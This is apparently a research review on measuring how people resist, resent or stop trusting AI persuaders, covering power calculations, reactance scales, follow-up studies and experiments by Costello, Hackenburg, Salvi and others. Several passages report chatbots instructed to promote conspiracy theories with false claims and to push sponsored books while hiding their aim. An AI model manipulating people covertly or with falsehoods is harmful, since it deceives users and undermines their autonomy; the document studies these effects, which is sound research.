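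*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers used a causal forest to estimate the *swing*, the gap between people's average change in belief under the two sets of instructions. The swing was 39.1 points in the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least easily moved quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Political identification made no reliable difference.

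The 17.5-point swing in the least movable quarter rules out a general backfire, in which people move away from whatever the model argues, but not a backfire in one direction. The model might have moved these people about 9 points toward whichever side it argued, or it might have raised their belief by 20 points when arguing for the theory and by 2.5 points when arguing against it.

None of the four experiments had a control group without persuasion. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier studies had found almost no average change in belief after an unrelated chat. That finding is a reasonable basis for estimating average persuasion, but not for counting individual backfires, because many scores in a control group can fall even if the average stays the same.

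### How many people a subgroup test needs

*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there. For a standardised effect d, a study with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. A backfire of 0.1 standard deviations, or 2.5 points if opinions have a standard deviation of 25, requires about 1,570 people per group. If the backfire occurs only in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the sample, the study needs 1,570 of *those* people in each group. That takes about 15,700 participants per group, or 31,400 in a study with two groups.

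| Backfire in the subgroup | People per group from the subgroup | Total per group if the subgroup is a tenth | Total per group, adjusting for first ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD (2.5 points) | 1,570 | 15,700 | 5,650 |
| 0.2 SD (5 points) | 390 | 3,900 | 1,400 |
| 0.4 SD (10 points) | 98 | 980 | 350 |

The last column assumes that first and second ratings correlate at 0.8 within the subgroup, so adjusting for the first rating removes 64% of the variance. Strong opponents usually have similar first ratings, so the reduction would be smaller for them. Recruiting more people from the subgroup is often cheaper than enlarging the whole sample. A short screening survey can find strong opponents or people who distrust AI, and the analysis can weight them back to their true share of the population.

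Many experiments are far too small to detect backfire in a small subgroup. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken conversations about feminism with 616 people in four conditions, or about 154 in each. Without adjusting for first ratings, a comparison of two conditions has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations. In a subgroup of one in ten, with about 15 people per condition, a backfire would have to reach about one standard deviation to be detected with the same power. The experiment is large enough for its main purpose, comparing average opinion change, but a small group might well react badly to a conversation about feminism. The paper cites earlier work in which people sometimes moved away from a model whose values clashed with their own.

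### Reporting "no backfire larger than X"

A small study can fail to find significant backfire even when backfire exists. An *equivalence test* assumes there is an effect large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. The tester first sets the limit for what matters, based on the threat model. For example, a 3-point loss among opponents might be acceptable for a campaign, but even half a point might be too much for a vaccine chatbot.

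Suppose the estimated effect among strong opponents is +1 point with a standard error of 2. The 90% confidence interval runs from −2.3 to +4.3. Its lower end is above −3, so the tester can report "no average backfire larger than 3 points among strong opponents" at the 5% significance level. With the same estimate but a standard error of 4, the interval would start at −5.6, and the tester could not report this. The tester uses a 90% interval instead of a 95% one because only the lower end matters here, and a 90% interval leaves a 5% risk of error on that side. Showing that an effect is negligible in both directions takes two such tests, one at each end.

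If the true effect is zero, ruling out a backfire larger than 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 1,240 people per group. If the AI persuades the subgroup by 0.1 standard deviations, about 310 per group are enough. To claim that none of eight subgroups backfired by more than 3 points, the tester needs to rule out a backfire that large in every one, so the result usually depends on the smallest subgroup.

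Aldahoul and colleagues did something similar for models that had no instructions to take a side. Before collecting the final data, they chose an odds ratio of about 1.56 between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning models as the smallest difference that would matter. The estimate was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17. This excludes both persuasion as large as 1.56 and an equally large backfire (1/1.56, or 0.64). A smaller backfire remains possible, down to an odds ratio of 0.82, which corresponds to 45% support compared with 50%.

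Their check on the balanced model is less convincing. They treat it as having no effect because the 90% interval for its odds ratio, 0.84 to 1.27, includes 1, but a very imprecise study would also produce an interval that includes 1. The interval also extends slightly beyond 1.25, the study's smallest meaningful odds ratio for a single condition, so it doesn't rule out a meaningful effect.

### What published AI experiments can exclude

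The clearest evidence that AI persuasion doesn't backfire among opponents as a whole comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. AI conversations moved people who initially disagreed by an average of 15.2 percentage points relative to the control group, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also reports that the chats in the study by Lin and colleagues moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

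A minority of opponents might still move away from the position. If a tenth of the opponents in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had moved 10 points away, the other nine-tenths would have needed to move 18 points towards it to produce the same average, which is well within what AI persuaders achieve. The researchers also take the small benefit of personalised arguments, about 0.4 points, as support for theories that people respond to messages in similar ways. But personalisation helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. A personalised argument would work no better on someone who reacts badly to every argument from an AI, so we can infer little from the small benefit about how many such people there are.

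In their 2026 subgroup analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, not with the control group, so the results can't show whether AI backfired in any subgroup.

The US results from Lin and colleagues help rule out another kind of backfire, in which a chatbot arguing for one candidate provokes the other's supporters into voting. When the model argued for the rival, supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 0.41 points in one camp and 0.23 in the other. The upper limits of both 95% confidence intervals were about 1.2 points, so any average increase was probably small. However, these figures compare answers before and after the conversation, without a neutral group to show what would have happened anyway, and most of these people already said they were certain to vote.

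When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, belief in them fell by 14.0 points, one of the largest apparent backfires in AI persuasion research. But in 62.5% of these conversations, the model ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so people were moving towards what it actually said. Testers should read the transcripts, or have another model classify them, before concluding from a negative score that the audience reacted against the message. Costello and colleagues also recruited only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, so they didn't test how firm believers or firm sceptics would react.

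Researchers could supply much of the missing evidence without new experiments by publishing how many people in the treated and control groups ended up on each side, split by where they started. The bounds would be especially tight for vote choice because most people keep the candidate they began with. If 97% of a candidate's initial supporters still support the candidate at the end in the control group, and 98% do after talking to an AI that favors the candidate, the AI can't have driven away more than 2% of them, apart from sampling error.

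## Measuring reactance, distrust and other reactions to an AI persuader

Opinion ratings don't show whether people resent the persuader, so a tester has to measure such reactions separately. Psychologists developed most of the methods to study reactions to leaflets, advertisements and speeches.

### Reactance

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), Brehm proposed that people believe they are free to do certain things, such as eat what they like or make up their own minds about a policy. When something threatens one of these freedoms, they feel an urge to restore it, which grows with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat. Someone who hears that they *must* support lowering the voting age to 16 can restore their freedom directly by opposing the policy. They can also restore it in ways that an opinion rating misses, such as dismissing the speaker as a fool.

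Brehm thought researchers could only infer reactance from its effects. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure it in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005), using messages about flossing and heavy drinking. They measure the threat to freedom by having participants rate how far they agree with four statements: that the message threatened their freedom to choose, tried to make a decision for them, tried to manipulate them and tried to pressure them. They measure the reactance itself by having participants rate how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they feel, and write down what they were thinking as they read. Coders then count the thoughts that disagree with the message or criticise it.

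Dillard and Shen tested whether reactance is anger, negative thinking, both acting separately, or a single state that shows up as both. The single-state model fitted their data best, and did so again in *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited* (2013), in which Stephen Rains combined 20 studies with almost 5,000 participants. A tester therefore needs to measure both anger and negative thoughts, because either alone can have another cause. A person may object to an argument out of interest, or get angry because the chat window keeps freezing.

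Chatbots can provoke reactance too. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) gave 158 people imaginary plans, such as ordering a burger or watering plants with a hose, and had a chatbot advise against them in one of three styles. The direct style ("You should not use a hosepipe") provoked more reactance than polite suggestions and left people less inclined to follow the advice, although participants found the polite chatbot boring. A third chatbot, which expressed disapproval as if by accident and then corrected itself, amused people but also provoked reactance. It was more persuasive than the direct chatbot and less persuasive than the polite one.

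All three groups received advice, so the direct style may just have persuaded people less, without pushing them away from the advice. Appeals to fear and guilt were also associated with less persuasion in Google DeepMind's experiments, though that pattern has several possible explanations.

### Recognising persuasion and arguing back

People can also resist without feeling threatened, because they recognise what the other side is doing. According to *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, 1994), people learn over a lifetime how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them, and use this *persuasion knowledge* to decide how to respond. Recognising persuasion isn't the same as resisting it, though. A shop assistant's compliment means something different to a customer who sees it as a sales technique, but that customer may still want the coat. To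 measure recognition, researchers usually ask people what the other side was trying to do and how sincere it seemed.

Counterarguing is the most visible form of resistance in a conversation, because people type their objections. Researchers can count phrases such as "but" and "however", or have someone rate each transcript. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, used a language model as the judge. It read two transcripts at a time and picked the one in which the participant argued more, and each transcript went through about 30 such comparisons. A statistical model then gave every participant a score θ, chosen so that

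P(person i judged more argumentative than person j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

If one person scores a point higher than another, the judge should pick the higher scorer about 73% of the time. Comparing two transcripts is probably easier than scoring each out of ten, but the judge could mistake long replies for argumentative ones. Testers should check some of its choices against human ratings.

Silent objections also don't appear in transcripts. Someone who types "ok, good point" may be thinking the opposite, which would show only if they listed their private thoughts. The simplest behavioural measure is whether people will talk to the AI again. Offering a real second conversation and counting how many people accept is better than asking whether they would.

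### How the questions change the answers

Asking people about manipulation can lead them to suspect it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked shoppers whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, about 12% reported bias. Only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, close to the roughly 20% expected from random guessing, so most of their answers seem to have been guesses.

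Questions that raise suspicion can also change the main result. If people are asked whether the AI pressured them before they give their second opinion rating, some may lower that rating to show that the pressure didn't work. The opinion question should therefore come first, followed by questions about feelings, which fade quickly, and then questions about thoughts and motives. An open question such as "What do you think your chat partner was trying to do?" should come before any question that mentions persuasion.

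Questions asked before the conversation carry the same risk. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* measured how risky participants thought AI was, and also asked about its benefits to avoid putting them in a negative mood about it. Asking such questions several days earlier would be safer still. To measure how much the questions matter, a tester can ask a random half of the participants about their reactions before the opinion rating and the other half after it. If the persuasive effect is 5 points when the reaction questions come first and 7 when they come second, asking them first lowered the measured effect by about 2 points.

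### Whether people object more to an AI

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* compares reactions to AI and human campaigners among 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to get in touch. The description randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would contact them, and whether the purpose was to inform or to persuade. Participants then rated the idea of being contacted on scales from 1 to 7, without having any conversation.

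| Outcome (1 to 7) | Persuading instead of informing, US | UK | AI instead of human, US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* | −0.23 | +0.02* | −0.03* |
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
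| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

*Not statistically significant.

People objected to persuasion and to AI for partly different reasons. In the US, persuasive intent raised the perceived threat to freedom by about half a standard deviation, while the use of AI raised it by about a tenth. But in both countries, the use of AI increased agreement with the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate" more than persuasive intent did. The objection to AI therefore looks more like disapproval of the practice than like reactance, and a questionnaire limited to anger and felt pressure would miss much of it.

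Willingness to take part hardly differed between AI and human contact. A campaign that counted only how many people agreed to talk could conclude that its chatbot had done no harm, even though people thought worse of the organisation. The researchers suggest that willingness was already too low to fall much further. This isn't very convincing, because average willingness was 3.58 in the US, and acceptability fell by more than half a point from a similar level. People may be willing to talk to an AI even if they disapprove of being contacted by one.

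In the UK, using AI worsened views of the organisation less when the purpose was to persuade (0.33 points) than when it was to inform (0.63 points), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A charity that offers neutral information may therefore lose more goodwill by switching to a chatbot than an openly partisan campaign would, although people still viewed AI persuasion most negatively.

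These penalties are probably near the high end. Participants had just written about an issue they cared deeply about, the campaign was on the opposing side, and the description openly stated its purpose. The experiment also compares only different kinds of contact, so it can't show how much goodwill an organisation loses by contacting people at all.

### Arguing less with a machine

Once a conversation starts, people may resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's starting view. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less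 openly, gave fewer reasons for their own view, and were more persuaded.

In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Defending a view reminds people of their reasons for holding it, which makes them harder to persuade, so people who don't bother to argue are easier to persuade.

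Tomaino and Jung tested the explanation by changing how much people argued. When participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer. This is better evidence than a correlation between arguing and persuasion would be, because stubborn people probably argue more and change their minds less. But an AI that can change its mind may also seem less certain or more human, which could affect persuasion in other ways.

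By contrast, in an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a language model reduced belief in conspiracies and other false claims whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. One reason to expect the AI label to matter, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, is that people may see AI as more neutral or less judgmental than a human expert.

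Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed* reports a follow-up in which participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds and were told to convert it to their conspiracy theory. The AI was as effective as before. This is hard to reconcile with Tomaino's finding that the AI's advantage weakens when people have the goal of persuading it. The subject may explain the difference. People can always find another reason to prefer evening exercise, but a conspiracy theorist may have no answer to a detailed factual rebuttal, however keen they are to argue.

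The disapproval found in the outreach experiment is also compatible with Tomaino's results, because people can think a campaign shouldn't use chatbots and still not bother to argue with one. Measuring only one of these reactions will give the wrong impression of how people respond to AI.

### Warnings about bias and motives

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people learn that an AI may be politically biased. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that trade deficits make a country poorer. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' view in three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a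 politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, or 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the share of people who completely abandoned their view was 22.1%, compared with 34.4% without a warning. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, as they would if the warning had made them defensive, and there was little sign that they dismissed the AI out of hand.

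The strongest warning also reduced trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to have another such conversation by 0.20. Because everyone talked to the same model, the warning caused these reductions, either directly or by changing how people experienced the conversation. The comparison can't show whether being persuaded by an AI reduces trust when there is no warning.

A more general warning had a larger effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* combines two experiments with 3,208 Americans on housing policy and 15 other political questions. Some participants read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. This warning and a more specific version, which also revealed which side the model would take, reduced opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval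 37% to 60%). The specific version worked no better than the general one.

These percentages depend on how much opinion changed without a warning, and that change may include more than persuasion. Both studies measured change from before to after in people whose views the AI mostly argued against, so part of it may be regression to the mean. Suppose opinion moves 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, and 2 points in each group are regression. The AI's own effect is then 6 points without a warning and 2 with one, so the warning removed two-thirds of the effect, not half. The 4-point difference between the groups is unaffected, so it is the safer figure to report.

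General trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100 after the second kind of warning, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.35 to a gain of 0.69. If trust scores have a standard deviation of about 25, the loss of trust that DiGiuseppe and Robison found amounts to 2.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 4. The two studies would then not conflict, because both intervals include small losses of about 1 to 2.35 points.

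A warning that reduces persuasion doesn't necessarily protect people. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, so their warnings made people more likely to keep a view that economists think is wrong. A better test would randomly pair the warning with an honest or a misleading model. If the warning halves the effect of both, people have become more sceptical in general. A useful warning would reduce the misleading model's effect and leave most of the honest model's effect intact.

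### Persuasion that shoppers didn't notice

If people resist persuasion mainly because they notice it, hiding it should help the persuader. Salvi and colleagues gave 2,012 regular e-book readers a choice of books, a random fifth of which were secretly sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others asked a chatbot for recommendations. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing. The table shows the average over all participants.

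| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the debrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
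| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

The instruction to hide the persuasion made it harder to detect but also much less successful. In the transcripts, models that were hiding their aim tailored their praise of sponsored books to the customer less often and voiced fewer doubts about the other books. They described sponsored books in 29 more words than other books, compared with 67 more when they didn't have to hide anything. Using these techniques less apparently reduced the models' success more than avoiding any resistance increased it.

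The comparison between open and hidden persuasion is also weaker than it looks, because the 61.2% group took part in January and the 40.7% group in February. The group with labels took part at the same time as the hidden-persuasion group, and the 14.8-point gap between them supports the same conclusion. The 5.7-point drop that labels appear to cause, however, comes from comparing groups in different months and could easily be due to chance.

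Resistance did appear after the debrief, when shoppers learned which books were sponsored. They had already chosen between keeping their book and taking $1, and now they could choose again. The share keeping the book fell by 5 percentage points from about 35%, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, on balance, changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as reactance. But a shopper could also calmly conclude that a book the chatbot was instructed to praise was probably not as good as it sounded. Asking shoppers about anger at that point would help separate the two explanations.

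### Trust in an AI that misleads

People don't necessarily resent an AI that harms them. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when told to promote it. More than a quarter of its supporting factual claims were false. Yet these participants' trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 points among those whose AI had argued against the theory.

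Participants also thought the promoting AI made stronger arguments, told them more that was new and was less adversarial. They rated both versions as about equally unbiased. The difference in trust is small, at 0.09 standard deviations, and in a second experiment with the standard GPT-4o a difference of the same size fell just short of statistical significance. (One sentence in the article, which pools all four experiments, gives the debunking AI the advantage, but the abstract agrees with the separate results.)

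Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting AI benefited from agreeing with people. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the promoting AI confirmed their suspicions, while the debunking AI challenged their judgment. Participants didn't learn that the promoting AI had misled them until the debrief, which also corrected its claims. Before the debrief, a test that measured harm by anger or lost trust would have rated the misleading AI slightly safer than the honest one.

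### Changed opinions without more respect

People may accept an argument without thinking any better of those who already agreed with it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against participants' views on immigration (1,862 people) or on the role of politics in schools (1,819 people). GPT-4 used a general message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn debate or a six-turn *motivational interview*, in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

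Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The researchers had expected the motivational interview to work best because it gives people less to argue against, but it was generally the weakest and had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. A gentle approach may provoke less resistance, but it also offers fewer arguments that might change people's minds.

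Argyle and colleagues also asked whether participants saw people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect. Respect clearly increased only after the two kinds of conversation about schools, perhaps because the model often argued for tolerance of different views there. Elsewhere, participants moved closer to their opponents' position without respecting them more, so narrowing a disagreement doesn't guarantee less hostility.

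### Choosing measures and interpreting lost trust

After the second opinion rating, most tests should include the four anger items, the four items about threats to freedom, and a box for listing thoughts. The neutral control group should answer these questions too, so the wording needs to make sense for a chat about travel ("my chat partner tried to pressure me"). The tester should ask separately about trust in this chatbot, in the organisation behind it and in AI generally, then offer a real second conversation. Coding the transcripts for counterarguing takes little extra effort. If participants didn't know who was persuading them, the tester should tell them and then repeat the opinion and trust questions.

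Suppose this produces a persuasive effect of +6 and a 5-point loss of trust in the chatbot compared with the control group. Comparing calm and angry people within the group the chatbot tried to persuade wouldn't show how much anger reduced persuasion. If calm people moved 9 points and angry people moved 1, the 8-point gap may not all be due to anger, because strong opponents are more likely to get angry and might have moved less anyway. To measure anger's effect, the tester has to randomly vary something that provokes it, such as whether the wording is direct or polite.

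As with the sales chatbot that drove customers to cancel, the cost of lost trust to an organisation depends mostly on who comes back. Suppose one chatbot moves opinion by 6 points per conversation, but only 30% of people accept a second one. A milder chatbot moves opinion by 5 points, and 60% accept. If the second conversation works as well as the first and nothing fades, the totals are

pushy chatbot: 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.8

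milder chatbot: 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8.0.

The milder chatbot is ahead after two conversations.

Whether a loss of trust is harmful depends on how trustworthy the AI was. People who lose trust in an honest vaccine chatbot may ignore good advice later, while people who stop trusting a chatbot that lied to them have started to protect themselves. Testers should therefore report the accuracy of the AI's claims alongside the trust scores.

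## Following people up over weeks and months

Someone who leaves a conversation persuaded may forget the arguments within a month, or discover that the chatbot lied. To detect such changes, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again later. The table shows four patterns they might find, using invented persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Time course | Right after | One week | One month | Three months |
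|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | +8 | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| Persistence | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Delayed growth | +2 | +4 | +6 | +6 |
| Late backlash | +8 | +7 | −3 | −4 |

In the last row, people learn after two weeks that the chatbot misled them. A test that ended with the conversation would give decay, persistence and late backlash the same score, and would make delayed growth look like a weak effect. *Retention* is the share of the immediate effect that remains. In the first row, it is 3/8, or 38%, after a month.

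### The sleeper effect

Psychologists call it a *sleeper effect* when a message's influence grows after a delay. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield compared US soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who hadn't. The two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it. The researchers suggested that soldiers had at first dismissed the film as propaganda, then forgotten where its arguments came from.

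In 1951, Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this idea by attributing messages to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trusted messages lost influence over time, while the distrusted ones held steady or gained slightly. People could still remember the untrustworthy sources, so Hovland and Weiss concluded that the mental link between source and argument had weakened.

Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, tried to produce a sleeper effect in seven experiments with 656 people in total. Agreement with messages from distrusted sources stayed flat over about two weeks, even though the experiments were large enough to detect a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. Messages from trusted sources did lose influence when people had no counterarguments ready. The gap in persuasiveness can therefore close without the distrusted source's message becoming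 more persuasive, which Gillig and Greenwald thought could explain the earlier results.

In one of their seven experiments, a message recommending huge daily doses of vitamin C left people less favourable to the idea than a control group that never received the message. Two weeks later, agreement had risen but was still below the control group's. Without that group, the fading backfire would have looked like a sleeper effect.

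Thirty years later, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets. Among people who received a message along with a reason to distrust it, agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations over time. It rose by the same amount among people who received no message, so the message doesn't explain the average rise. The rise was 0.25 when the reason for distrust came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the arguments. Theory had predicted a larger rise under those conditions, which makes the result more credible than a pattern found by searching the data. However, the typical group had only 27 people, and the conditions varied between studies instead of being randomly assigned within one.

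A proper test needs four groups. Suppose a chatbot argues for looser gambling laws, and some people learn that a casino company paid for it. The table shows invented figures for average support, out of 100.

| Group | Right after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Told about the casino's campaign, no argument | 48 | 50 |
| Argument alone | 58 | 55 |
| Argument, then told about the casino | 52 | 55 |

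Among people who hear that casinos want the change, the argument's effect grows by only 1 point, from 52 − 48 = 4 points at first to 55 − 50 = 5 points later. Comparing the last group with the "neither" group would suggest a sleeper effect of 3 points, because support rises by 3 points in the last group and stays level in the other. But that comparison includes the fading reaction to the casinos' involvement, which at first lowers support by 2 points even among people who never hear the argument.

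The sleeper effect matters for AI because warnings and disclosures give people reason to distrust a message, but that distrust may fade before the influence of the arguments does. Fake news labels seem to have this problem. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) found that warnings on false headlines helped only briefly.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

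The longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. The four experiments included 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. The first three were about UK policy. The table shows each human group's effect relative to the neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
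|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions for everyone and did about eight hours of paid research. In every group except the random laypeople, the most persuasive person won £1,000. During coaching, debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

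The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers held it to human speed and message length. Conditions with more claims were more persuasive. But the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. A persuader could therefore mislead people without immediate backlash but face it later if those people found out.

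In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people, or about 69%, rated the same positions again after five to ten months (median ten). AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points (−1.1 to +1.9), so it may have disappeared. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than humans.

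Both immediate figures come from the conversations covered by the follow-up, so the fall isn't due to comparing different people. AI retained about 14% of its effect and humans 5%, but these shares are imprecise. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the intervals run from 3% to 26% for AI, and from a slight reversal to 26% for humans. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, though they reused their preregistered statistical models.

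The results rule out a late backfire on average for AI, though some people may still have ended up further from its position.

About four and a half months after their conversation, the donors received a new £1 bonus and could donate again. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (−2.2 to +5.0). Some people may have felt they had already given their share, which would reduce later donations even if they still thought well of the charity. Asking about their attitudes to the charity would help to distinguish this from persuasion that had faded.

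### What other follow-ups found

Shorter follow-ups have produced very different retention figures. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted people one month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) followed up 3,412 people five weeks after they had talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a human advocate's video, both in favour of immigration. Both groups still viewed immigration more favourably than a placebo group did, and there was no detectable difference between the chatbot and the video. But in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used GPT-4 to argue people out of conspiracy theories and found that the effect had not diminished after two months.

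Retention can even differ between questions in the same study. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk to Americans about transgender rights, fitting its arguments to each person's moral values, while a control group had no conversation. One week later, the estimated effect on agreement with statements about rights was almost unchanged (0.088 and then 0.087 on the study's scale). The effect on willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, fell from 0.231 to 0.043, and the effect on warmth towards transgender people fell from 3.9 points out of 100 to 1.7.

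The researchers conclude that the gains diminished, which fits two of the three measures. All three later estimates were too imprecise to exclude zero. How much of the gain in warmth lasted also depends on the statistical method. The warmth figures above, which adjust for dropout and for people's earlier answers, imply that 43% of the gain remained. A simple comparison of averages gives a gain of 5.2 points at first and 3.8 a week later, which means 73% remained.

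A finding of no decay can be just as uncertain. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) studied whether talking to an AI makes people more willing to admit they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 both immediately afterwards and 14 days later. However, the 95% confidence interval for the change was about −0.09 to +0.09, so the true effect could have shrunk or grown by almost half.

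*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for 18 weeks after GPT-3.5 had argued to them for a legal market in kidneys. The chatbot used utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative arguments, while the control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. All four kinds of argument worked at first. After seven weeks, only the narrative arguments still had an effect, though the pooled results still showed a change after 18 weeks.

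Only stories had a significant effect at seven weeks, but the other arguments may have had effects too small to detect, because only 449 people were left, about 90 in each of the five groups. To show that the effect of stories lasts longer, researchers have to compare the later effects directly, not just check which ones are significant.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of whether AI voices could shift party preferences, with more than 3,800 people. After one week, the effect of AI conversations was 0.8% and that of AI audio clips was −0.72%. The negative figure has no confidence interval, so it could be a small backfire or noise.

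| Study | Subject | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | Transgender rights | 1 week | 19% to 99% retained, depending on the question |
| *GPT-4o System Card* | Party preference | 1 week | Close to zero |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% retained |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK politics | 1 month | 36% to 42% retained |
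| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Undiminished |
| Sheen | Kidney markets | 18 weeks | Some change remained |
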